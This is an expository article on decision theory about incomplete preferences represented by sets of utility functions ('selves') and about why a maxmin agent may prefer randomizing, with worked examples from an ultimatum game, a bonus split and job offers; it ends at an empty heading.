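# Randomizing as a hedge when preferences are incomplete: maxmin choice among several selves

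## What does it mean for preferences to be incomplete or split among several selves?

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it finds neither at least as good as the other. This usually happens because two things the agent values conflict, and it has no settled rate for trading one against the other. Suppose a worker must decide how to share a 100-dollar bonus with a colleague who did half the work. Under option A, she keeps 90 dollars and the colleague gets 10; under option B, each gets 50. She cares about both money and fairness and may be unable to rank the two splits, but she still has to choose one. Decision theorists have explored the idea that she should sometimes choose by lottery, as a hedge between money and fairness. Whether this is good advice depends a good deal on what is incomplete about her preferences and how she deals with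 it.

### Preferences over lotteries

An agent's preference relation is the set of comparisons of the form "x is at least as good as y" that the agent accepts. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, the agent strictly prefers x. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. If neither is at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable. Completeness is the axiom that no two options are incomparable. Preferences can violate completeness and still satisfy transitivity, which requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

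Most of the theory concerns lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. The axiom that ties preferences to such averages is independence. Under this axiom, lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when a 30% chance of p with a 70% chance of any third lottery r is at least as good as a 30% chance of q with a 70% chance of r. The same holds for every other proportion. The argument for the axiom is that if r turns up, the choice between p and q made no difference, and if it doesn't, the agent faces a comparison it has already made. The axiom does not suit every kind of mixture. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory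 on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, note that few people's tastes in mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar obey it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built the standard theory in the 1940s, showed that an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single utility function. McCarthy and colleagues quote them calling it "very dubious" whether the idealization of completeness was appropriate. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) was the first systematic attempt to do without it. Aumann thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but completeness was the one he also found hard to accept as a standard of rationality, since it requires a person to have a verdict on every conceivable pair of lotteries.

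### Incomparable is not the same as equally good

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell whether the worker is indifferent between A and B, in which case she could just pick either one, or finds them incomparable. In a slightly improved option, A+, the employer adds three dollars to A, so that she gets 91 dollars and her colleague gets 12. A+ is better than A on both counts, since she has more money and the gap shrinks from 80 dollars to 79. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also have to be better than B, by transitivity. But three extra dollars do little to settle a conflict between money and fairness. If she still cannot rank A+ against B, then she was not indifferent between A and B, and since she preferred neither, they were incomparable.

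The same pattern appears when the stakes are larger. In *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2021) give the example of choosing between studying to become a lawyer and studying to become a philosopher. Few people who were undecided between the two would be swayed by slightly cheaper textbooks. Incomparability has limits, though. If the employer raises the colleague's share in A to 90 dollars, A ties with B on fairness and beats it on money, so the worker can rank the two.

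The test relies on the agent's judgments, which choices alone may not reveal. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002) observes that a person who picks x over y either will or will not take a small bribe to switch. Someone who equates preference with choice can therefore classify every case as strict preference or indifference, leaving none as incomparable. Bewley rejects equating the two. In his view, a preference ordering explains some of a person's choices, and the rest may be erratic without being irrational, because they were never aimed at a goal.

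Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, raises a different objection, that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness. "Better than" may be a vague term, and A+ and B may be a borderline case, much as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Gustafsson (2013) likewise holds that the argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate. The distinction matters a lot for the metaphysics of value, but probably less to the worker, who lacks a verdict to act on either way.

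### From axioms to selves

If completeness goes and the other axioms stay, what replaces the single utility function? A set of them. The theorem is due to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, who published it in 2004; Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, restates and extends it. Suppose a preference relation is transitive, satisfies independence and is continuous, which means roughly that comparisons holding all along a sequence of lotteries also hold at its limit. (Every option must also be at least as good as itself.) Then there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

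p is at least as good as q if and only if Σ p(z)u(z) ≥ Σ q(z)u(z) for every u in U,

where the sums run over the outcomes z. Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation.

The reasoning is geometric and easiest to follow with finitely many outcomes. Moving from q to p shifts probability from some outcomes to others. Under independence, whether the move is an improvement depends only on the shift, not on the starting point, so we can consider the set of all improving shifts. Independence also implies that scaling an improving shift up or down leaves it improving, and transitivity then implies that the sum of two improving shifts is improving. Continuity ensures that the set includes its boundary. The set is therefore a closed convex cone, and every such cone is the intersection of a family of half-spaces, each with a flat boundary through zero. Each half-space corresponds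 to a utility function and contains the shifts that raise its expected value. If preferences are complete and the agent is not indifferent among everything, the cone is itself a half-space and one utility function is enough to represent the preferences. If they are incomplete, at least two are needed, and the number depends on the cone's shape. As the cone narrows, the agent can rank fewer pairs.

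(The history is less tidy than the result. Aumann (1964), in a correction under his original title, withdrew one of his 1962 theorems as first stated and repaired it under stronger assumptions. Even the modern theorem has an edge: Leonetti shows that, for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes and a natural notion of continuity, it holds when the stock of outcomes is countable and can fail when it is not.)

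Each function in U ranks every lottery on its own, as the utility function of an agent with complete preferences would. We can therefore call the functions selves and the rule that joins them a unanimity rule, under which one option is at least as good as another only if every self agrees. Leonetti offers this reading, with examples that include public policy, where the selves are different people, and a car buyer weighing price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. The selves might also be tastes that the agent suspects it will have later. The mathematics doesn't require a divided mind, and saying that a self "prefers" an option means only that its function assigns that option a higher number.

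On this view, the worker has two selves. Let the money self's utility be the number of dollars she keeps, and the fairness self's utility be 100 minus the gap between the two shares.

| Option | Worker / colleague | Money self | Fairness self |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 10 | 90 | 20 |
| A+ | 91 / 12 | 91 | 21 |
| B | 50 / 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both selves put A+ above A, and they split on either of these against B, which is the pattern the small-improvement test looks for.

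The theorem determines the set U only up to changes that preserve every unanimous ranking, so it would be a mistake to read U as a literal list of the worker's selves. Multiplying the fairness self's utilities by ten, adding 500 to them, or including a third self whose utilities are the average of the other two leaves the worker's preference relation unchanged. Unanimity never compares one self's utilities with another's, so any rule that does will need a further reason for putting them on one scale.

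### Tastes and beliefs

The worker knows everything relevant about her two options, but her preferences don't settle which is better. An agent that wants only money can be just as stuck if it doesn't know how likely things are. Suppose a ticket costs 4 dollars and pays 10 if it snows tomorrow, and a buyer knows only that the chance of snow is between 30% and 60%. The expected result is then somewhere between a loss of 1 dollar and a profit of 2, so the buyer cannot rank the ticket against keeping the cash.

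Bewley studies this case. His agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and prefers one gamble to another when the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, compare this model with one in which the agent has one probability distribution and many utility functions. They call the first condition indecisiveness in beliefs and the second indecisiveness in tastes.

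The two cases are formally similar, and much of the best-developed theory concerns beliefs, so results for one are often applied to the other, though they do not always hold. A weather forecast could narrow the ticket buyer's range of probabilities, but no forecast would tell the worker how much a dollar's worth of unfairness ought to bother her. From here on, "selves" refers to those of a person with conflicting tastes, like the worker.

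### What unanimity leaves open

Suppose now that the worker may also submit a mixture, in which the employer applies split A with probability t and split B otherwise. The money self's expected utility, 50 + 40t, rises with t, while the fairness self's, 100 − 80t, falls. The selves therefore disagree about how to rank any two different values of t, including 1 (A for certain) and 0 (B for certain). Since no two options are comparable, she may choose A, B or any mixture of them under unanimity.

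Whenever one self strictly prefers A to B and another strictly prefers B to A, both rank any mixture of A and B between the two, so they never unanimously prefer a mixture to A or to B.

A mixture can do more when the menu has a third option. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. One trade gives the consumer four apples for two oranges, another gives four oranges for two apples, and the consumer prefers neither to making no trade. Yet a fair coin toss between the trades yields, on average, one more apple and one more orange. If one self counts only apples and the other only oranges, both prefer the toss to making no trade, as they do whenever the chance of the first trade is between one third and two thirds. Lederman finds this hard to accept, since the consumer will end up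 with one of the two trades, never the average, and prefers neither to making no trade. His proposed axiom, Negative Dominance, forbids strictly preferring one lottery to another unless some possible outcome of the first is strictly better than some possible outcome of the second. He proves that this axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. The multi-utility theorem assumes independence, so anyone who applies it to such preferences must reject Negative Dominance.

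Even then, the consumer gets no advice on which trade to make, or on whether to toss the coin instead of picking one outright. Some philosophers accept this. Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), argues that people often have to act before they have resolved a conflict of values, and that a rational act need only be "admissible", not optimal. Bewley accepts that his theory cannot predict a choice among undominated options, and he adds an assumption of inertia, under which the agent stays with the status quo unless an alternative is unanimously better. This assumption doesn't help the worker with a blank form, who has no status quo to stay with.

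She needs a completion, a rule that extends her partial ranking to a full one. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) describe the situation with two relations, an incomplete one for the preferences an agent can justify to others and a complete one for the choices it ends up making. Whenever the first relation ranks two options, the second must rank them the same way. Many rules meet this requirement.

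A rule can compare every pair of options and still not be a completion. Suppose the worker counts one option as at least as good as another whenever at least one self thinks so. She can now compare everything, but her comparisons are not transitive, so they don't form a ranking. A is at least as good as B according to the money self, and B is at least as good as A+ according to the fairness self, yet A is plainly worse than A+. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) discuss the counterpart of this rule for beliefs, called justifiable preferences, in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*.

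Fixed weights do better. If she gives her selves equal weight and takes the numbers in the table at face value, A scores 55 and B scores 75, so she chooses B. Every true mixture scores between the two, so she gains nothing by flipping a coin. Under any other weights, too, a mixture can tie with the better option but never beat it.

A more cautious completion judges each option by the self that fares worst, which is the maxmin rule. Gilboa and colleagues derive its counterpart for beliefs from unanimity plus a condition they call Caution, under which the agent chooses an option free of the uncertainty over any uncertain option that is not unanimously at least as good. Their derivation does not carry over directly to the worker, because it assumes that the agent has no conflict of tastes. A sure 50 dollars has the same utility for their agent whichever probabilities are right, so it provides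 a fixed standard for judging uncertain options. For an agent with several selves, even a sure 50 dollars may be worth something different to each self.

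## Why would a cautious agent with conflicting selves toss a coin?

The maxmin rule, which judges each option by the self that fares worst, gives a lottery p the score

V(p) = min over all u in U of Σ p(z)u(z),

and the agent chooses whatever scores highest. V(p) is the lottery's maxmin value, and the self with the lowest expected utility is its worst-off self. The rule is a genuine completion, because if every self finds p at least as good as q, the lowest expected utility for p cannot be below the lowest for q. In the worker's case, the fairness self is worst off under A, which scores 20, and the money self is worst off under B, which scores 50. If she has to pick one split outright, she picks B.

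The agent first averages over the lottery's outcomes separately for each self, then takes the lowest of these averages. Because the averaging comes first, a lottery can score higher than any of the options it might yield.

### Hedging with a fair coin

Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, give a simple example in which someone must accept or reject an unfair offer of money. One of her selves cares only about her own earnings and the other only about equality. Their utilities are as follows.

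| Choice | Material self | Fairness self | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Accepting and rejecting both score 0, because each leaves one self with nothing. The coin gives each self half of what it could have had, so the maxmin value rises to 2.5. A mixture is a hedge if it scores higher than every single option on the menu, as this one does.

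Suppose she accepts with some other probability p. The material self's expected utility is 5p, which rises with p, and the fairness self's is 5(1 − p), which falls. The maxmin value is the lower of the two, so it rises from 0 to 2.5 at p = 0.5 and then falls back to 0 at p = 1.

The same thing happens more generally. Take any two lotteries, p and q, and a mixture that gives p with probability t and q otherwise. Each self's expected utility for the mixture is t times its expected utility for p, plus 1 − t times its expected utility for q. The first of these utilities is at least V(p) and the second is at least V(q). Since this is true of every self, it is true of the one that is worst off under the mixture, and therefore

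V(tp + (1 − t)q) ≥ tV(p) + (1 − t)V(q).

V is concave because it is the minimum of a set of linear functions. So if p and q score the same, any mixture of them scores at least as high. A ranking with this property is called convex. With finitely many selves, a mixture of two tied options scores strictly higher than both unless some self is worst off under both. That self gets the same utility however the coin lands, so the mixture scores no higher than either option.

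A coin can be worth tossing even when the options don't tie. If the employer applies split A with probability 25% and split B otherwise, the worker's money self has an expected utility of 60 and her fairness self 80. The mixture therefore scores 60, the lower of the two, compared with 50 for B.

Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, argues that a cautious agent would toss a coin because it already expects the worst from a definite choice. Whichever option it picks, it will judge that option by the standard on which the option does badly. A coin toss can also end badly, but the agent expected that anyway, and the toss leaves open the possibility of a good result.

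### How often to accept an unfair offer

Ong and Qiu apply the rule to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide 20 euros with a receiver. If the receiver accepts, both get the proposed amounts, and if she rejects, both get nothing. In their version, she may also choose a probability of accepting. (They ran the game as an experiment, and most receivers did randomize.)

Let a be the receiver's share, which is at most 10. The material self's utility from accepting is a. The fairness self's utility from accepting is k − γ(20 − 2a), where 20 − 2a is the gap between the two players, γ measures how much the gap bothers her, and k is a positive constant that makes the two selves' utilities comparable. If the receiver rejects, both players get nothing and there is no gap, so the material self's utility is 0 and the fairness self's is k.

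If she accepts with probability p, the maxmin value is

V = min{pa, k − pγ(20 − 2a)}.

The first expression rises with p whenever the offer is above zero. The second falls whenever the split is unequal. If accepting outright would leave the fairness self below the material self, the two lines cross somewhere between p = 0 and p = 1, and V is highest where they meet. Setting them equal gives the best acceptance probability:

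p* = k / (a + γ(20 − 2a)).

Suppose the proposer offers 4 euros, with k = 10 and γ = 1. Accepting gives the material self 4 and the fairness self 10 − 12 = −2, so it scores −2. Rejecting gives them 0 and 10, so it scores 0. The agent does best by accepting with probability 10/16, or 0.625. This gives the material self 0.625 × 4 = 2.5 and the fairness self 10 − 0.625 × 12 = 2.5, so it scores 2.5.

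If accepting would leave the fairness self at least as well off as the material self, then the material self is worst off whether she accepts or rejects. Since the material self does better the more often she accepts, she always accepts and has no reason to hedge by randomizing.

Keeping k and γ the same, other offers work out as follows.

| Offer | Accept | Reject | Best acceptance probability | Value of mixture | Gain over better single option |
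|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −6 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 4.29 | 2.29 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 6.67 | 0.67 |

Ong and Qiu first prove that when γ is above one half in this model, the receiver strictly prefers randomizing to either definite choice, and her acceptance probability rises with the offer. To see why the threshold is one half, suppose she is at the best mixture, where both selves have the same expected utility, and the offer goes up by one euro. The material self gains p, because she keeps the extra euro whenever she accepts. The fairness self gains 2γp, because the gap shrinks by two euros. If γ is above one half, the fairness self gains more, which leaves the material self worst off, so she should accept more often. Below one half the reverse holds, and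 a better offer should, oddly, make her accept less often.

The strict preference for randomizing does not hold when the offer is zero. The material self gets nothing whether she accepts or rejects, so no mixture can score above 0, and rejecting outright already scores 0. The formula still gives an acceptance probability of 0.5, but following it is no better than rejecting.

The second proposition concerns how much the receiver would pay for the right to randomize. Ong and Qiu assume this amount increases with the gain in the last column of the table, and they show that the gain first rises and then falls as the acceptance probability goes up. For low offers, the better single option is to reject, which always scores 0, so the gain equals the mixture's value and grows with the offer. Once accepting becomes the better option, its value rises faster than the mixture's, so the gain shrinks.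 The gain peaks where accepting and rejecting have equal value. With these numbers, that happens at an offer of 5 and an acceptance probability of two thirds, so the hedge isn't always worth most when the coin is fair.

### Deriving the rule from axioms

Ong and Qiu assume that the receiver follows the maxmin rule. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, started instead from an agent's ranking of lotteries and worked out when the agent ranks them as if by that rule. As Cerreia-Vioglio restates them, the axioms are:

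- **Weak order.** The ranking is complete and transitive.
- **Continuity.** For every lottery q, the set of lotteries at least as good as q and the set of lotteries no better than q both include their boundaries.
- **Convexity.** If p and q are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- **Best outcome.** Some sure outcome is at least as good as every lottery.
- **Best-outcome independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the best outcome, in the same proportion, does not change how they rank against each other.

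If there is a best outcome, a ranking satisfies the other four axioms exactly when there is a closed and convex set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q if and only if min over u in U of Σ p(z)u(z) ≥ min over u in U of Σ q(z)u(z).

All the functions in U give the best outcome the same utility. (In the ultimatum game with k = 10, the best outcome is the even split, which gives both selves 10.)

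The last axiom is a weaker form of full independence, which the maxmin rule violates. Mixing a lottery with an arbitrary outcome may help one self more than another, and so change which self is worst off. But the best outcome is worth the same to every self, say 1. If the agent mixes p with it, giving p a probability of t, each self's expected utility becomes t times what it was, plus 1 − t. The same self is still worst off, and the score is tV(p) + 1 − t. The score of q changes in the same way, so the two lotteries keep their order.

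Convexity is the axiom that allows the agent to prefer a coin toss. Cerreia-Vioglio shows that if there are finitely many outcomes and the ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and convex, the agent acts as if it had many selves and judged each option by the lowest evaluation any of them gives it. Each self's expected utility may first be transformed by that self's own increasing function, so the selves need not start with a common scale. Maccheroni's rule is the special case in which these functions leave expected utility unchanged.

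Cerreia-Vioglio also connects these rankings with incomplete preferences. If we keep only the comparisons in the agent's full ranking that still hold when both lotteries are mixed with any third lottery in any proportion, the result is usually incomplete. It follows a unanimity rule, and the full ranking is a cautious completion of it. So any agent whose ranking satisfies these conditions behaves as if it had conflicting selves and resolved the conflict cautiously. This doesn't prove that the agent is conflicted, because a representation theorem describes only a pattern of choice, which could have another cause.

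### When a coin is never worth tossing

An agent that maximizes expected utility, like the worker when she gives her selves fixed weights, can never do better by mixing two options than by choosing the better one. It may be willing to toss a coin when it is indifferent, but it would never pay to do so.

This result doesn't require full independence. Under the betweenness axiom, if A is at least as good as R, then any mixture of the two is no better than A and no worse than R. Betweenness covers only mixing two options with each other, whereas independence covers mixing them with any third lottery. The difference matters because people often violate independence. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, describe an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 for sure and an 80%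 chance of 4,000, and also between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both. More than half took the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the chance of 4,000 in the second.

This pattern, a version of the Allais paradox, is compatible with betweenness, and many theorists built models that keep betweenness but drop independence. A strict preference for randomizing is a bigger departure because it violates both. In Ong and Qiu's first table, for example, accepting and rejecting each score 0, but tossing a coin between them scores 2.5.

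Some theories without betweenness also give the receiver no reason to randomize. Ong and Qiu show this for cumulative prospect theory, in which people evaluate outcomes with a function v and replace the probability p with a decision weight w(p). The value of accepting with probability p is

v(R) + w(p)[v(A) − v(R)],

where R is the result of rejecting and A the result of accepting. Since w(p) rises with p, the best choice is p = 1 if she prefers A and p = 0 if she prefers R. Distorting probabilities is not enough to make a coin attractive here.

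Cerreia-Vioglio cites a review by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho of about twenty experiments that tested betweenness, almost all of which found consistent violations. In half of them, most violations were in the direction of convexity. These results are evidence against betweenness but weaker evidence for convexity, since most violations in the other half did not fit it.

### Is it reasonable to be this cautious?

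Maxmin is an extreme form of caution. It scores each option by the self that rates it lowest, so in Maccheroni's words, quoted by Cerreia-Vioglio, "the most pessimist" self "gets the upper hand over the others". It is not obvious why anyone would treat their own values that way.

One defence borrows from the theory of uncertain beliefs. In *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized the counterpart of maxmin for beliefs, which evaluates each act by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a prize goes to anyone who names the colour of the next ball. Naming either colour might have no chance of winning, but choosing the colour with a fair coin wins half the time whatever is in the urn. An agent who fears being wrong about the urn therefore has a clear reason to toss the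 coin.

The parallel is closest when the agent doesn't yet know what it will want. Cerreia-Vioglio mentions choices about future consumption, and environmental policies whose physical effects are clear but whose economic value is not. In such cases, an agent may fear that an evaluation it now takes lightly will turn out to be correct. In an everyday example from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, someone thinks a lottery with equal chances of $0 and $10,000 might be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 to her. If asked what she would pay for it, she may well say $3,500 at most.

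The worker has nothing left to learn about her options, so she may have no mistake to guard against. Ong and Qiu say that their receiver dislikes being indecisive because settling a conflict between selves takes time and effort, like reaching a consensus in a group. That explains why she would want a quick rule, but weighting the selves equally would be just as quick.

Perhaps the better argument for her is that maxmin doesn't sacrifice one value to another. Loseto and Lucia (2023), in *Deliberate Randomization under Risk*, note that the same mathematics describes a "Rawlsian planner", after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how well the worst-off group does. Such a planner protects the worst-off people because they have to live with the result. The worker's selves are only utility functions, though, and none of them suffers when it scores low. If she wants to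 protect her concern for fairness, it has to be because she thinks fairness matters, and then it is reasonable to ask how much it matters.

Without a lottery, cautious choice can also depend on trivial differences. Ong and Qiu imagine a hiring committee that assesses two candidates on two criteria. Candidate A scores 1 + ε on the first criterion and ε on the second, where ε is a tiny bonus due to bias, while candidate B scores 0 and 1. A's lowest score is ε and B's is 0, so a committee that follows the maxmin rule and can't randomize always hires A. If it can randomize, it gives each candidate a 50% chance, which makes the expected score (1 + ε)/2 on both criteria. The bias then no longer affects who gets hired. This argument supports adding a lottery to the maxmin rule, but a committee that doubts the rule could just as well drop the rule instead.

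Organizations sometimes adopt rules this strict. Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*, study firms, such as electricity companies, that maximize expected profit while keeping some measure of risk below a cap. They prove that this is equivalent to a maxmin problem over a family of utility functions, each of which penalizes exceeding the cap at a different rate. For a plan that respects the cap, the lowest evaluation is its expected profit. For a plan that breaches it, the evaluations have no lower limit, because the penalty rate can be arbitrarily high. Maxmin is natural here because the firm wants a cap that no amount of profit can justify breaching. In an example with a French stock index and a cap on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, a euro below a certain threshold counts 6.6 times as much as a euro above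 it. With a cap on the worst 1%, it counts 22 times as much. Kahneman and Tversky's median estimate of this ratio for people was 2.25.

### The selves that maxmin ignores

If one option gives two selves utilities of 5 and 5, and another gives them 4.9 and 1,000, an agent following maxmin chooses the first. A loss of 0.1 to the worst-off self outweighs a gain of 995 to the other. The rule also ignores how seriously the agent takes each self. If the worker has a third self, representing a taste she barely recognizes as her own, that self can determine her choice if its utilities are low enough.

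Maxmin can also treat two options as equally good when one self strictly prefers one of them and no self prefers the other. In the earlier example of the receiver who is offered nothing, the material self's utility is 0 whether she rejects or accepts half the time. The fairness self's utility is 10 if she rejects and 0 if she accepts half the time. Maxmin scores each option by the lowest utility among the selves, so both options score 0.

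To repair this, Loseto and Lucia propose that the agent choose an efficient option from those with the highest maxmin value. Roughly, an option is efficient if no alternative makes some self better off without making another worse off. The test applies first to the worst-off selves as a group, then to all the selves together. They prove that, with finitely many selves, at least one of the options tied for best is always efficient. For the receiver who is offered nothing, the efficient choice is to reject. Maskin (1979) gives axioms for another remedy, lexicographic maximin, which breaks a tie at the lowest level by comparing the next-lowest, and so on up. Neither remedy helps with 4.9 and 1,000, because the options in that case don't tie.

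For that, the agent has to be less cautious, but it can still prefer to toss the coin. Suppose it adds up the square roots of its selves' expected utilities. The square root grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a gain counts for more when it goes to a self that has little, but every self's gain counts. The option with 4.9 and 1,000 now wins easily. In Ong and Qiu's first table, accepting and rejecting each score about 2.24 and the fair coin scores about 3.16, so the agent still prefers to toss. The coin's advantage shrinks as the curve gets straighter and disappears only when it becomes a straight line. The agent then adds up the utilities themselves, and accepting, rejecting and tossing all score 5. Ong and Qiu also mention their 2020 paper with Arts, in which an agent averse to uncertainty about its own preferences may also choose to randomize.

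## When does a mixture beat every single option, and which mixture is best?

A fair coin was the best mixture in Ong and Qiu's first example only because the two selves were mirror images of each other. When the options are lopsided, the best odds are usually uneven, and sometimes no lottery beats the best single option.

Suppose someone has two job offers. Self 1 cares about pay and self 2 about free time, and their utilities are already on one scale. Job A pays well but leaves little free time, so its utilities are 9 for self 1 and 1 for self 2, written (9, 1). Job B gives (2, 6). Under the maxmin rule A scores 1 and B scores 2, so if she must pick a single job, she picks B.

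If she takes A with probability t and B otherwise, and sticks to the result, self 1's expected utility is 2 + 7t and self 2's is 6 − 5t.

| Probability of A | Self 1 | Self 2 | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 1/3 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

As in the ultimatum game, the maxmin value is highest where the two expressions are equal, at t = 1/3. The best mixture therefore puts probability 1/3 on A and is worth 13/3, or about 4.33, more than twice as much as B. A fair coin also beats both jobs, but it is worth less than the best mixture because it puts too much probability on A.

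Loseto and Lucia prove that with two options and two selves, whenever mixing helps at all, there is a single best mixture and it gives both selves the same expected utility. Solving for it gives

probability of A = (gap under B) / (gap under A + gap under B),

where the gap is the difference between the two selves' utilities for that option. Here the gaps are 8 under A and 4 under B, which gives 4/12. The agent leans away from whichever option divides its selves more.

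Oddly, when a job gets better for one self and no worse for the other, the best mixture can include it less often. Suppose job A's salary goes up, so that A now gives (12, 1). The gap under A widens to 11, and the best probability of A falls from 1/3 to 4/15. This happens because self 1 now gets more from each chance of A, so some of that probability can move to the other job to help self 2. Both selves end up with about 4.67.

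### A test for two options

With any finite number of selves, some mixture of A and B beats both options exactly when every self that is worst off under A strictly prefers B, and every self that is worst off under B strictly prefers A.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose some self is worst off under A and does not prefer B. It gets V(A) from A and at most V(A) from B, so it gets at most V(A) from any mixture. A mixture's maxmin value is the least any self gets from it, so no mixture beats A. The same argument works with A and B swapped.

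To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose it holds and A scores at least as high as B. If we start with A for certain and shift a little probability to B, every self that was worst off under A gains. Some of the others may lose, but each of them started above V(A), and since there are finitely many, a small enough shift keeps them all above it. The resulting mixture scores higher than A, and therefore higher than B.

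This second argument used only the condition on the selves that are worst off under A, the better option. The condition on the selves that are worst off under B follows from it. Such a self gets V(B) from B, which is at most V(A), and gets at least V(A) from A. It therefore prefers A unless all these numbers are equal. If they were equal, it would also be worst off under A and indifferent between the two options, which the condition at A rules out. So the agent only needs to find the better single option and check whether all the selves worst off under it prefer the other one. In the job example, B is the better single option, and self 1, which is worst off under B, prefers A by 9 to 2.

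Loseto and Lucia prove a more general version by the same kind of argument. On any menu, an option or mixture is best exactly when no alternative is strictly better for all the selves that are worst off under the original choice. Selves above the minimum don't affect this test, because a small enough change can't lower them to the minimum.

Even when its selves disagree, the agent may do best by choosing a single option. Suppose A gives (9, 5) and B gives (8, 7). Self 1 still prefers A and self 2 still prefers B. Under B, self 2 is the worst-off self, with a utility of 7, and it already has the option it prefers. Adding a chance t of A lowers its expected utility to 7 − 2t. Self 1 gains, but the rule ignores that gain because self 1 was already better off, so the agent should choose B for certain.

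Loseto and Lucia state the condition for two selves differently. The selves must disagree about which option is better, and neither may be worst off under both. The example just given fails this condition because self 2 is worst off under both options. With three selves, the condition no longer guarantees that a mixture beats both options. Let A give (3, 9, 4) and B give (2, 1, 8). Self 3 prefers B, the others prefer A, and no self is worst off under both. But self 1 gets 3 from A and 2 from B, so no mixture can score higher than the 3 that A scores alone.

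Adding a third self can also make many mixtures tie for best. If the third self gets 4 from either job, A gives (9, 1, 4) and B gives (2, 6, 4). No mixture can then score above 4, and every mixture that takes A with a probability from 2/7 to 2/5 scores exactly 4.

### When there is a compromise

Suppose the person with two job offers receives a third, compromise offer, C, which gives both selves the same utility c. If she takes C with probability q and otherwise follows some lottery M over A and B with maxmin value V(M), her overall maxmin value is qc + (1 − q)V(M), because C is worth the same to every self. This is a weighted average of c and V(M), so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The highest possible V(M) is 13/3, so she should take C outright if c is above 13/3 and ignore it if c is below.

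If C gives (5, 5), then mixing is pointless. If it gives (4, 4), she should still take A with probability 1/3 and B otherwise, and never C, even though C is by far the best single option, with a worst case of 4 against 2 and 1 for the others. Having C available reduces the benefit of randomizing from 7/3 to 1/3, though. If using a lottery has any drawback for her, including the embarrassment of explaining it to an employer, she may well settle for C.

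Uneven compromises are harder to judge by eye. Suppose C gives (4, 5). Its maxmin value is still only 4, which is below 13/3, but it now belongs in the best mixture. She should choose A with probability 1/9 and C with probability 8/9, and never choose B, which gives both selves 41/9, or about 4.56. C helps because both selves prefer it to a lottery with a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of B, which gives them (3.75, 4.75). Loseto and Lucia show that a mixture can't be best if all its worst-off selves would gain from replacing some lottery over the options it uses with something else on the menu. If C gave (4, 4), no such replacement would be available, since no lottery over A and B gives both selves less than 4.

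Sometimes the agent can choose a sure compromise that does exactly as well as the best mixture. The worker with the 100-dollar bonus had to choose between keeping 90 dollars, which gave her money and fairness selves scores of 90 and 20, and an even split, which gave them 50 and 100. The two selves' scores differ by 70 in the first case and 50 in the second, so her best mixture takes the unequal split with probability 5/12 and gives each self an expected score of about 66.7. But if the employer lets her divide the money as she likes, she can keep 66.67 dollars and give her colleague 33.33. Her money self then gets 66.67, and so does her fairness self, because the shares differ by 33.33.

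A lottery can't beat every single option when the agent can blend the options smoothly and no self minds the blend more than it minds the average of the extremes. A lottery is more useful when there is no good option in between. Someone choosing between two jobs, for example, can't do half of each, and half of each might be worse than either if she could. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann find a similar pattern in planning problems in *“Dice”-sion–Making Under Uncertainty*. When the planner knows the probabilities, and both the measure of risk and the set of feasible plans are convex, some fixed plan is best. When the planner doesn't know the probabilities and is averse to that, there is always some problem in which a random plan strictly beats every fixed one. The problems they use to establish this have gaps in the set of plans, as when some quantity must be a whole number.

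### Many options

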